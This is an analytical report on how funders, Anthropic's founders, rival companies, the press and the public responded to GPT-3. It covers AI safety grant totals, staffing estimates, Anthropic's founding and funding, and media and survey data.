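Estimates for a single year can differ by a factor of almost five. For 2022, McAleese's total is $118.7 million. Open Philanthropy's database lists 47 grants under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" that year, worth $72 million, and three grants of over $10 million each make up more than half of that. Ajeya Cotra, who took over the foundation's technical AI safety grants that autumn, put them at about $25 million for the year. Her figure leaves out policy research, but that can't fully explain the gap, because two of the technical grants in the database, one to the nonprofit Redwood Research and one for a group of projects on deep learning, add up to $25 million. Cotra must have defined the category or dated the grants differently.

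The labels have caused larger errors. One reader of *Historical EA funding data*, a spreadsheet compiled in August 2022, calculated from the downloadable database that Open Philanthropy had given only $1.8 million to AI so far that year, a tenth of what FTX had given. The compiler replied that the download kept only one label per grant, so a grant of over $13 million labelled both "Longtermism" and "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" had lost its AI label. Open Philanthropy also took months to publish many grants. A later list shows about $59 million in AI grants dated between January and August 2022.

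Even the year of a grant can be unclear. Karnofsky and Berger mention a major grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for research on trends in AI and computing, among the highlights of 2021. The database dates what appears to be the same grant, worth $13.3 million, to March 2022. Counting it in 2021 instead would make the 2021 and 2022 totals nearly equal.

Following a single programme is one way to avoid these problems. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, which supported doctoral students in machine learning, cost $2.3 million for each of the 2019 and 2020 classes, $1.0 million for the 2021 class and $1.84 million for the 2022 class. A foundation that wanted many more AI safety researchers because of GPT-3 might have expanded this programme first. But the amounts depend on how many suitable students applied, so the drop is only weak evidence about the foundation's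 intentions.

### What a trend line can show

*Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis from July 2022, used 107 grants from 2015 to 2021, converted to 2020 dollars. A straight line fitted to the seven yearly totals rises by $9.3 million a year and accounts for 42 percent of the variation between years (R² = 0.42). If there were no trend, random variation would produce a slope at least this steep, in either direction, about 11 percent of the time (p = 0.11). The size of individual grants had no detectable trend.

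The analysis describes the result as 90 percent confidence that annual giving had grown, but a p-value does not give the probability that a trend is real. The standard error of the slope is $4.9 million. With only seven data points, this gives a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about $3 million a year to a rise of about $22 million.

A single line fitted to the whole period also has the same slope before and after GPT-3, so it cannot show a break in 2020. A better test is to fit a line to the earlier years and see how far the later ones depart from it. McAleese's totals were $1.2 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. They rose by an average of $12.3 million a year from 2015 to 2019. Continuing that line gives $73 million for 2021, slightly below the actual figure of $90.8 million.

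Five points this scattered predict very little, however. The 95 percent range for 2021 runs from zero to almost $200 million. Donors could have given twice as much as the trend implied, or cut their giving sharply, without standing out from earlier years. The total for 2020 doesn't help much, because OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in late May, when funders had probably already settled many of that year's grants.

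GPT-3 may have changed what donors paid for more than how much they gave. In 2022 Open Philanthropy put $14.5 million into alignment projects that used deep learning systems, and another $1.2 million into four grants with "language model" in their titles. Those four included a study at Northeastern University of how large language models work internally, and research on language models that behave in ways their users don't want. Yearly totals would not show whether the foundation had moved this money from mathematical theory to experiments on models like GPT-3.

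### Money from cryptocurrency

The totals above exclude the largest gift to an AI safety organisation in this period. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave cryptocurrency worth $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. This is almost twice the $336 million that McAleese estimates Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety from its founding to the end of 2023. The gift's size reflected token prices during that year's boom, and GPT-3 probably had little to do with it.

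The institute also spent the money slowly, and selling so large a holding would have lowered its price, so the gift added far less to the field's funding in practice than on paper. One estimate of the field's budget assumed that the institute might get $300 million from the holding and give away $30 million a year. A tally for 2024 put its AI safety grants at about $5 million.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also benefited from the boom. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave it $15.6 million in cryptocurrency, and Buterin gave it $4 million. Together these gifts equalled the total that the main funders in McAleese's tally granted in 2020.

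FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, set up its Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for work on the long-term future. McAleese estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August. Ought, which was developing a research assistant based on language models, received $5 million. Other grants included $1.5 million for theoretical work at Cornell, $490,000 for a student programme, and $250,000 for an AI Impacts survey on when AI will exceed human performance.

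According to *Historical EA funding data*, about $97 million of the FTX fund's early grants went to long-term causes, with more for biosecurity ($30 million) than for AI ($20 million). The AI money went to 76 recipients, some of whom received as little as $50,000 for six months of research. The fund could move quickly, but it arrived because a new donor had become very rich, not because existing donors had changed their minds about AI.

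FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many of the fund's recipients had to return money they had received after 11 August. McAleese's $32 million figure may be too high if some earlier grants went unpaid.

Subtracting that sum from the 2022 total leaves about $87 million, slightly less than in 2021, but this doesn't remove all of FTX's influence. *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants* argues that the new money also let Open Philanthropy give more to EA Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund. Some grants by other donors in 2022 may therefore have depended on FTX too.

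### Open Philanthropy's missing grantmakers

Open Philanthropy lost most of its AI grantmakers in the year after GPT-3. In October 2023, while recruiting for the team, Cotra described how this happened. Daniel Dewey ran the technical programme at first, and Catherine Olsson had joined by about 2019. By 2020 or 2021 Nick Beckstead was managing them both, with Asya Bergal working half time. In 2021 Beckstead, Olsson and Dewey left for other jobs, and Beckstead went on to run the FTX Future Fund.

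For a while nobody was in overall charge of technical grants. Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's two chief executives, handled the larger ones himself, including those to Redwood Research. Bergal handled smaller ones, such as the doctoral fellowships and a call for proposals that Beckstead had started. Karnofsky then moved to other work, and Bergal turned full time to bringing new people into the field.

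Cotra started making grants in autumn 2022, and FTX collapsed within weeks. She spent her first months on emergency grants for people who had been counting on the Future Fund, and didn't start a more normal programme until late January 2023. Throughout this period the foundation had at most a few people who could judge a technical proposal.

After about $25 million in technical grants in 2022, the foundation recommended a similar amount in roughly the first nine months of 2023. Cotra remarked that both figures were considerably larger than annual technical giving in the several years before, even though fewer staff had been working on these grants. Large grants to organisations the foundation already knew need relatively little staff time. Finding and assessing new groups takes more, so the staff shortage probably affected small and unfamiliar projects most.

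Cotra thought the team could "pretty readily double" its giving with more people to assess grants, carry out research and run operations. If that was also true in 2021, Open Philanthropy could have become convinced that AI was advancing quickly and still have been unable to spend much more. The totals alone therefore do not show whether it was unconvinced by GPT-3 or was persuaded but short of staff.

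In May 2022 Open Philanthropy's leaders, Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, planned to double overall giving that year and to hire more than 30 people, with over 100 hires in four years. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* reported that the foundation's staff had more than doubled in two years to about 110. Annual giving had nearly doubled to over $750 million, about a year later than planned. Cotra's team was still recruiting in October 2023. In 2025 Berger, who had become sole chief executive, judged that the foundation's spending on AI safety had been too slow.

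### Counting the people

The equivalent of about 400 full-time staff worked on AI safety in 2022, according to an estimate made that year. The same researcher's updated count for 2025 is about 1,100. These totals include technical safety staff and people working on policy, governance and advocacy.

| Type of work | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 | Implied growth per year | Growth in the fitted trend |
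|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | 21% |
| Other | 100 | 500 | 71% | about 30% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | |

The implied annual growth rates come from comparing the two totals three years apart. Technical staff doubled, which is growth of 26 percent a year (the cube root of 2 is 1.26). Other staff grew fivefold, or 71 percent a year (the cube root of 5 is 1.71). The fitted trends come from curves the researcher drew through estimates for every year from 2010 to 2025.

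The fitted rates are lower mainly because of a shortcut in those yearly estimates. The researcher knew when each organisation was founded and roughly how many people worked there in 2025, but not its size in between, so the model gives every organisation its 2025 size from the year it was founded. Google DeepMind has 30 technical safety staff in the data, so the model counts 30 in 2010, the year the company was founded. This makes the estimates for the early years too high and the growth since then too low. The model estimates that about 50 people were in the field in 2015, but one person who was in it at the time remembers at most 30.

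The shortcut also puts growth in the wrong years. Suppose an organisation opened in 2021 with five people and had 50 by 2025, after hiring most of them in response to ChatGPT. The model would show 50 new jobs in 2021 and none afterwards. In the researcher's graphs, the number of technical staff climbs slowly until about 2020 and then rapidly. The rapid rise may be a response to GPT-3, but the graphs can only suggest when organisations started, so they would look the same if people had founded small groups around 2020 and expanded them three years later.

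An earlier version of the model assumed each organisation started with one person and added staff at a steady rate. It gave fewer than 50 technical staff for 2016, whereas the new version gives more than 100. Some of the difference comes from organisations the first count missed. Better coverage also makes growth between 2022 and 2025 look faster than it was, so the implied rates are probably too high, while the fitted rates are probably too low.

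All these numbers are approximate. The researcher estimated each organisation's size from its staff page, LinkedIn and published work, and at first listed one organisation twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. The counts mostly exclude people at AI companies who work on safety only some of the time. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the 2025 count might be too low by 50 to 100 percent.

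The AI companies grew faster. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in 2025, an increase of 78 percent a year. McAleese guessed in 2023 that only 5 to 20 of OpenAI's staff worked on safety, with a similar number at DeepMind and 10 to 40 at Anthropic. Multiplying such guesses by typical salaries, and doubling for overheads, gave an estimate of about $32 million a year in safety spending at these three companies and the smaller firm Conjecture. That would have added substantially to the philanthropic total. Anthropic's investors had put in far more, but their money also paid for building models.

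### How much donors give now

Donors now give far more than past grants suggested in July 2022. The trend line in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* reached $105 million for 2025, and forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, expected $70 million. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and its AI fund lists $324 million in grants for 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide to donors.

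| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |

These figures are Manifund's, and those for Coefficient Giving cover more than AI safety. The $409 million includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks, and the $1 billion is Coefficient Giving's planned spending on all such risks in 2026. The bulletin's figures for all 13 funders total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but some money is counted twice because donors sometimes give through one another. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November 2026.

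Public databases may understate the latest spending. A comment on the 2025 update of *Historical EA funding data* suggested that Coefficient Giving's database might be missing as much as half of that year's grants for catastrophic risks. Manifund found no entry for a $160 million grant announced in July 2026, which is more than all the main funders combined gave in 2022.

The increase did not come immediately after ChatGPT. If its giving had followed the 2015–2021 trend, Open Philanthropy would have given about $80 million to AI work in 2023, but it gave only about $46 million to AI safety that year and about $64 million in 2024. Some of the jump in 2025 may come from a change in how the foundation groups its grants, but the increase is too large for that to be the main reason. If donors took two years to give much more after something as widely noticed as ChatGPT, the lack of a clear jump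 in the two and a half years after GPT-3 is only weak evidence that they ignored it.

A shortage of grantmakers is still one likely cause of such delays. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, an April 2026 announcement, predicted that AI safety would soon receive billions of dollars and said the field lacked the people to distribute the money well, especially to small projects. The project's founders planned to test their new database of funding opportunities with $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000.

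## Why did Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI, and was the company a response to GPT-3?

After GPT-3, AI safety received money from investors as well as grants. In 2021 and 2022 investors put $704 million into Anthropic, a new AI company, about three times what the main safety funders gave in grants from 2020 to 2022. Several of its founders had built GPT-3 at OpenAI. If they started Anthropic because of GPT-3, the response to GPT-3 was much larger than the grants alone. But some of them had believed in scaling before GPT-3 existed, and most of their statements about leaving OpenAI were made years later, when it had become their main competitor.

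### Who left

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He had helped to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had set the direction of research with Ilya Sutskever. He and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably do more research and less product development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thanked Amodei. Amodei told his colleagues that they all shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence. OpenAI gave Mira Murati, who had led the launch of the API, a new post covering research, products and partnerships. Altman said that making AI safer was a key part of her job.

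More people left than "a handful" implies. The LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* includes a list of departures compiled from Twitter, LinkedIn profiles and a report by Gwern Branwen. The table adds Jared Kaplan, a physicist who had worked part time at OpenAI, and shows who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper and the January 2020 paper on scaling laws.

| Person | GPT-3 paper | Scaling laws paper |
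|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Yes | Yes |
| Tom Brown | Yes (first author) | Yes |
| Jared Kaplan | Yes | Yes (first author) |
| Sam McCandlish | Yes | Yes |
| Tom Henighan | Yes | Yes |
| Ben Mann | Yes | No |
| Jack Clark | Yes | No |
| Amanda Askell | Yes | No |
| Daniela Amodei | No | No |
| Chris Olah | No | No |
| Nicholas Joseph | No | No |

At least eight of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors went to Anthropic, along with half of the scaling laws paper's ten. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, had been OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Olah was known for research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

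Paul Christiano left OpenAI separately in early 2021. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion wondered what safety research remained at OpenAI, and another replied that Jan Leike had just joined to lead it. A third took the loss of Olah and Clark as a sign that OpenAI was worse for AI risk than they had thought. Outsiders were already linking the departures to safety before the founders publicly explained why they had left.

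### Two rounds of investment

Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, of $124 million, on 28 May 2021, exactly a year after the GPT-3 paper. Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led the round. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The round was 6.5 times the average for a company at that stage, according to Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup*.

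The company said it worked on AI safety and research, and mentioned GPT-3 and scaling laws among the team's earlier work. Dario Amodei said the company wanted to build more capable, general and reliable systems and then deploy them, but would focus on research first. The announcement gave no reason for the split from OpenAI and did not mention catastrophic risk. Tech Brew's report linked the company's goals mainly to hidden biases in language models, so a newspaper reader in 2021 could easily have missed what worried the founders most.

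The second round, in April 2022, raised $580 million. Anthropic had about 40 staff by then and wanted the money for large-scale experiments. Sam Bankman-Fried led the round and put in about $500 million through FTX. Two of his close colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested, as did Tallinn. About 70 percent of Anthropic's early funding therefore came from the same source as the FTX Future Fund. When FTX went bankrupt that November, its stake in Anthropic became one of the assets to be sold to repay its creditors.

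Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried also funded AI safety grants, so their investment in Anthropic looks like part of the same effort. But the field was small and its members knew one another, so their backing was not an independent judgment of the company. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI work, is married to Daniela Amodei. Whatever their motives, the investors received shares in return, so the money was not a donation. Anthropic sold stock to the public in November 2026, and Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, puts its market value at more than $1 trillion.

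### The reasons for leaving

Disagreement over commercial products is the explanation best supported by evidence from the time. OpenAI had launched its first commercial product, the API, earlier in 2020. In its announcement that December, OpenAI said the new project would be less concerned with products. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, wrote that the founders left partly because they thought OpenAI cared too much about commercial products and too little about safety. They planned from the start to deploy their systems, so they were not opposed to selling AI. Amodei told Kahn that at first they had no idea how, or when, they would make money.

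Amodei gave a broader reason in a July 2023 interview that appears in Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He said that after making GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group within OpenAI held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues: that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without limit, and that scaling alone would not give a model good values, so safety work was also needed. The people who held both beliefs trusted one another and left to start a company together.

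By 2023 ChatGPT had made an early belief in scaling look farsighted, so Amodei had an incentive to stress it. But there is earlier evidence for both beliefs. Branwen named him in 2020 as one of the strong believers in scaling at OpenAI, and he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. Still, this explanation doesn't show why the group had to leave. Sutskever believed in scaling too, and OpenAI had a safety team and had just called safety a company-wide priority.

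In a 2025 podcast interview, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, Amodei emphasised a loss of trust and denied that technical disagreements had driven him out. He had led the GPT-3 project, but the people above him made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and when to release models, and he had stopped believing that they were sincere. NDTV's account is milder: he left over differences in vision and approach. Several former Anthropic employees told Nolan in November 2026 that the founders thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted to control such a powerful technology. Some added that Altman and Amodei did not get on.

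The journalist Karen Hao writes in a book about OpenAI that members of the group, including Amodei, complained to individual board members about how Altman had handled the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3. They believed he had decided both matters in advance while letting his opponents think they still had a say. OpenAI's board heard similar accusations of manipulation when it briefly removed Altman in 2023, and an internal investigation later cleared him.

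Keach Hagey, a biographer of Altman, found a more personal quarrel, mainly between Amodei and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarises Hagey's reporting. One early argument was over whether OpenAI might one day sell artificial general intelligence to governments, or to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Brockman was open to the idea, and Amodei found it completely unacceptable. They later fought over the language-model projects, where Amodei tried to limit Brockman's influence. Amodei also felt he was denied recognition and kept out of important meetings, including one with Barack Obama.

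Hagey nevertheless found plenty of evidence that safety was a real reason for the split. Anyone who expected scaling to produce an extremely powerful technology would care a lot about who controlled it, so the founders may not have been able to separate the dispute over safety from the one over power. Hao also concluded that both were involved. The details warrant some caution because almost all come from interviews given after the two companies had become rivals.

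Anthropic's present structure suggests that control still matters to the founders. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. A single share belonging to the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The founders left OpenAI because somebody else made the important decisions, and they have arranged to make those decisions at Anthropic themselves, which fits both a concern for safety and a wish for power.

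### How much GPT-3 had to do with it

Hagey dates the first disagreements between Amodei and Brockman to 2016 and the struggle over the language models to 2018 and 2019, so GPT-3 did not start the conflict. But it gave OpenAI a product to sell, which turned a disagreement about how the company might one day release a powerful model into a dispute about an actual product. According to Hao, Amodei had wanted OpenAI to build the largest model it could but not release it immediately. OpenAI opened the API to outsiders within weeks of publishing the GPT-3 paper.

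GPT-3 also made leaving urgent. One of those who left with Amodei told Hao that the group felt they were "on a clock", because the scaling laws implied that the cost of competing would keep rising. At Branwen's estimate of $5 million for GPT-3's computing, Anthropic's first $124 million would have paid for a model trained with 25 times as much computing, and the $580 million round for one with more than a hundred times as much. A new company could still raise such sums in 2021 and 2022, but the founders had good reason to think that one would soon be unable to raise enough, since two more tenfold increases in computing would have brought the price of a single model to tens of billions of dollars.

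Anthropic's choice of research also suggests a link to GPT-3. Anthropic reported that by April 2022 it had begun to trace the source of pattern-matching in large language models, an ability closely related to few-shot learning. It had studied why some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, as three-digit addition did in GPT-3. It had also trained models to be "helpful and harmless". These were the main things the GPT-3 paper had left unexplained or unsolved.

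GPT-3 probably determined when the founders left and what they worked on, though not their basic views. It is less clear whether they would have left without it. They might have fallen out with Altman and Brockman over some other product, but a group that left in 2018 would have had no GPT-3 to show investors. Anthropic's founding is good evidence that people who already believed in scaling acted quickly once they had the result. It hardly shows that GPT-3 changed anybody's mind, because Amodei and Kaplan were extending the scaling curve before most other researchers had heard of it.

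GPT-3's influence on three smaller organisations of the same period varied. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3, so it would probably not have existed without the paper. Several members cared about AI safety, but the group's best-known early products were a large collection of training text and a series of language models that anyone could download. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021 to work on the theory of making AI systems honest and controllable. He had been thinking about this for years and did not regard GPT-3 as much of a break with the past, so the model was at most a minor cause. Redwood Research, which also started in 2021, began by training a language model to avoid writing about people getting hurt. GPT-3 and similar models made that kind of experiment practical, but there is little evidence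 that GPT-3 itself prompted the founders to start the organisation.

### Safety research and the unreleased chatbot

In April 2022, Anthropic had about 40 staff, and the whole AI safety field had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers. Some of Anthropic's staff built models or ran the office, and several had already worked on safety at OpenAI, so the company added fewer than 40 people to the field, though its researchers may have got more done in a place where they set the priorities.

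Anthropic did real research, some of it new. In the Fortune interview, Amodei explained a technique called constitutional AI. Developers write down a set of principles instead of relying on people's ratings, as instruction tuning often does. The model answers a request, a second copy of the model checks whether the answer follows the principles, and the developers use these judgements to train the first. People can at least read the principles to understand why the model behaves as it does, whereas they can learn very little from an average of a thousand people's ratings.

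Much of this work also improved the products. A model that follows instructions and seldom makes things up is safer in one sense and also easier to sell. Amodei told Kahn that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety research and what businesses wanted. This makes it hard to decide how much of the $704 million paid for safety. Interpretability work on small models has little commercial value in the short run and clearly counts as safety spending. The cost of training a large model that researchers study and the company later sells could reasonably count as either safety or commercial spending.

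Supporters have stronger evidence in Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its chatbot, Claude, to its own disadvantage. Claude was working by the summer of 2022. *Anthropic*, Singh's November 2026 magazine history of the company, describes employees debating on Slack whether to release it. Some feared that a successful release would push other laboratories to rush out their own chatbots with less testing. Amodei was worried enough about this to hold Claude back, and the company used it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Anthropic did not formally introduce Claude until March 2023, after a few partners, including Notion and Quora, had tested it for months.

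Amodei told Time magazine two years later that he suspected holding Claude back had been the right decision. Anthropic certainly lost out by waiting, because OpenAI got the attention that comes with being first. The decision was also consistent with what Hao says Amodei had wanted for GPT-3, which supports Amodei's claim that he and OpenAI's leaders had disagreed about releases. But releasing Claude that summer might have started the race only three to six months sooner. Anthropic also kept developing more powerful models while it waited, so the decision delayed public competition but did not slow the technology much.

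### Did the founders speed AI up?

Some critics within the AI safety community regard Anthropic's founders as moderate accelerationists, people who worry about AI but repeatedly choose to advance it. Their case begins at OpenAI, where, Hao reports, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand top-of-the-line chips at once in a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver. At the time, researchers considered a model large if it needed a few dozen chips. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but Amodei argued that OpenAI should get as far ahead as possible and then use its lead to make the model safe before releasing it. He and his co-authors then published the scaling laws and the GPT-3 paper, which showed competitors that the method worked and roughly what it would cost.

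One could reply that somebody else would soon have built such a model, since GPT-3 was only about one or two years ahead of the trend on Penn Treebank. But Branwen had found no comparable rival five months after the paper. The critics guess that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. The benchmark seems to better support an estimate of one or two years, though even that is uncertain because OpenAI's own GPT-2 had helped set the trend.

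Amodei also defended the work by saying in the podcast interview that GPT-2 and GPT-3 were originally by-products of safety research, according to The Decoder. He said that he and his future co-founders had developed a way of training models on human feedback, but GPT-1 was too weak for it to work, so they needed larger models to test it on. The GPT-3 paper only partly supports this account. It names learning from human judgements as a promising next step but reports no experiments of that kind, and its many tests measure how well the model performs. Even if safety was the original purpose, it had a small place in the published result. The technique later made ChatGPT easy to use, so the safety research also hastened the commercial boom.

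Christiano has defended early scaling on different grounds. If researchers had held back while chips kept getting cheaper, somebody could later have made a sudden leap by using far more hardware at once, leaving society little time to adjust. In hindsight, he thinks this danger was real and avoiding it probably mattered more than the extra safety research slower progress would have allowed. The critics answer that using more chips leads manufacturers to make more, so early scaling may have increased the hardware available later instead of using it up. They add that any company in a hurry could make the same argument. Nvidia's growth since 2020 somewhat supports their first point, but nobody can observe how quickly AI would have improved if OpenAI had waited.

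The second part of the charge is that the founders added another competitor by starting Anthropic. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top", in which careful developers succeed commercially and rivals have to compete on safety. In the podcast interview, Amodei's main example was the policy Anthropic published in 2023, which ties the development of stronger models to stronger safeguards. He said it helped people inside other companies argue for similar rules. Even if he is right, the same competition also rewards whoever has the most capable model. In spring 2023, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was seeking money to build a model ten times more capable than the best then available.

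Anthropic's relations with the safety movement have since become much worse. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed". On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI without people directing it. In Mowshowitz's reading, the October filing makes recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. He also finds that the company plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly.

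Most of the evidence that Anthropic intensified competition, however, dates from after ChatGPT. Before then it had no public product, and hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of its chatbot. Between 2020 and 2022 the founders probably accelerated AI mainly through the work they had already done at OpenAI. In the same period Anthropic itself contributed interpretability research, new training methods and at least one act of restraint that put it at a disadvantage. Any count of the safety response to GPT-3 should therefore include Anthropic, but at well below the $704 million it raised, since much of that money was for building larger models.

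## How did the press, rival companies and governments react to GPT-3?

GPT-3 was the biggest AI news story of 2020, though most newspapers took seven weeks to cover it. Rival companies also reacted slowly, but by autumn 2022 they had built about a dozen models of similar scale, hardly any of which the public could use. Governments wrote a lot about AI in these years, but very little of it concerned large language models, and most of it would probably have been the same without GPT-3.

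### A paper in May and headlines in July

The GPT-3 paper came out on 28 May 2020 "to no fanfare", as Branwen recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. From June, some of the first outsiders to use the API posted results on Twitter that showed GPT-3 writing poems, playing chess and turning plain-English descriptions into code for web pages. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Ben Cottier's study of how other organisations caught up with GPT-3, dates the surge of excitement to these demonstrations rather than to the paper.

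The press coverage fits that account. Dale's (2020) review of the model's commercial uses, *GPT-3*, lists eight headlines from well-known outlets. ZDNet's appeared on 1 June, and the other seven between 20 July and 26 August. Anyone could judge a poem written by GPT-3, whereas the main evidence in OpenAI's paper was benchmark scores. But the demonstrations also made the model look better than it was, because people often ran the same prompt several times and posted only the best result. Altman tweeted that the hype was "way too much" and that GPT-3 sometimes made very silly mistakes.

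On 8 September The Guardian published an essay headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The newspaper had asked GPT-3 to convince readers that robots come in peace. In a note at the end, the editors explained that GPT-3 had written eight essays and that they had combined the best parts of each. Critics objected the same day. The Next Web (2020) quoted one, Leufer, who would rather have seen all eight essays and thought that combining them misled anyone who skipped the note. Dale called the note disingenuous, and thought the newspaper's human contributors might feel insulted by its claim that editing GPT-3 was no different from editing a person. The opinion editor, who was pleased with the result, told Press Gazette in *Guardian opinion editor was blown away by AI written comment piece* (2020) that GPT-3 had an interesting perspective, and suggested that it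 might write about Donald Trump's re-election if he won that November.

The essay was about whether machines would destroy humanity, so catastrophic risk did reach a mass audience, though as a joke. Most serious coverage moved, as Dale describes, from awe to some worry about humanity's future, then to relief that the model was still a long way from Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. The articles were usually more sober than their headlines. They reported that GPT-3 drifted into nonsense in long texts, repeated the prejudices in its training data and stated falsehoods as readily as facts.

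*GPT-3 AI language tool calls for cautious optimism* (2020), a briefing published that September, lists similar concerns. It warns about stereotypes in systems that businesses and governments adopt, pressure for AI that can explain its decisions, and embarrassing failures that could lead to cuts in public funding for AI research.

This coverage was a mostly fair description of GPT-3 itself. But the researchers who had shortened their timelines were worried about its much larger successors, and showing that the existing model was unreliable did not address that worry. Few reporters seem to have asked what would happen if the trend continued.

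One study found that American articles about AI became more negative in tone after GPT-3, but this is probably a coincidence. Paluch (2026), in *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, analysed 14,752 American articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence". Software scored how positive or negative the language was in the month before and the month after three OpenAI releases. The tone became significantly more negative only after GPT-3. But most coverage of GPT-3 began on 20 July, more than a month after both the paper's publication and the opening of the API. In June 2020, after protests over the killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or paused sales of facial recognition to the police, and articles about those decisions would also have used the phrase "artificial intelligence".

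### How much the public noticed

Tweet counts give the best measure of how much less attention GPT-3 drew than ChatGPT. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama et al., 2023) counted 237,190 English-language tweets about GPT-3 and 1,751,065 about ChatGPT up to 26 March 2023, after removing those from accounts that looked automated. GPT-3 had been available for almost three years by then and ChatGPT for less than four months, so GPT-3 averaged about 230 tweets a day and ChatGPT about 15,000. Some of the GPT-3 tweets date from after ChatGPT's release, so GPT-3's daily average before then was probably even lower.

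Image generators also drew more attention than GPT-3. Midjourney, which opened in March 2022, had 350,419 tweets in a year. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024), which covers 14 languages, also shows modest activity in 2020 and 2021, a rise after OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and a far larger rise after ChatGPT. Before DALL-E 2, English speakers posted about 100 tweets a day on all such tools combined.

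Search data also suggest that public interest was limited before ChatGPT. Stewart (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, used Google Trends, which measures the relative popularity of searches, not their number. From OpenAI's founding in 2015 until ChatGPT, Americans usually searched for the company less often than for Blockbuster Video, a rental chain that closed in 2014. Searches for OpenAI then rose about fifteenfold within three months. Even people with technical jobs seem to have paid limited attention. Terms such as "LLM" (large language model) were already in use on the publisher O'Reilly's training platform because of GPT-3 and similar tools, but O'Reilly's *The ChatGPT Surge* (2023) dates the surge in searches to November 2022.

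Stewart found that searches about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, had roughly quadrupled in the two years to February 2023, with no obvious jump after ChatGPT. Part of that growth could be a delayed effect of GPT-3. But the searches started from almost nothing and ended at about the level of searches for colonising the moon.

News coverage of AI in general was also sparse before ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) counted an average of 132 AI articles a month in its sample of news sites over the six months before ChatGPT's release, and 842 a month afterwards. Some of the sites had published almost nothing about AI before the release. GPT-3 could therefore have been the biggest AI story of 2020 without most readers hearing of it.

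The longest opinion series tracks whether Americans feel more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figures below, in percent, are from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |

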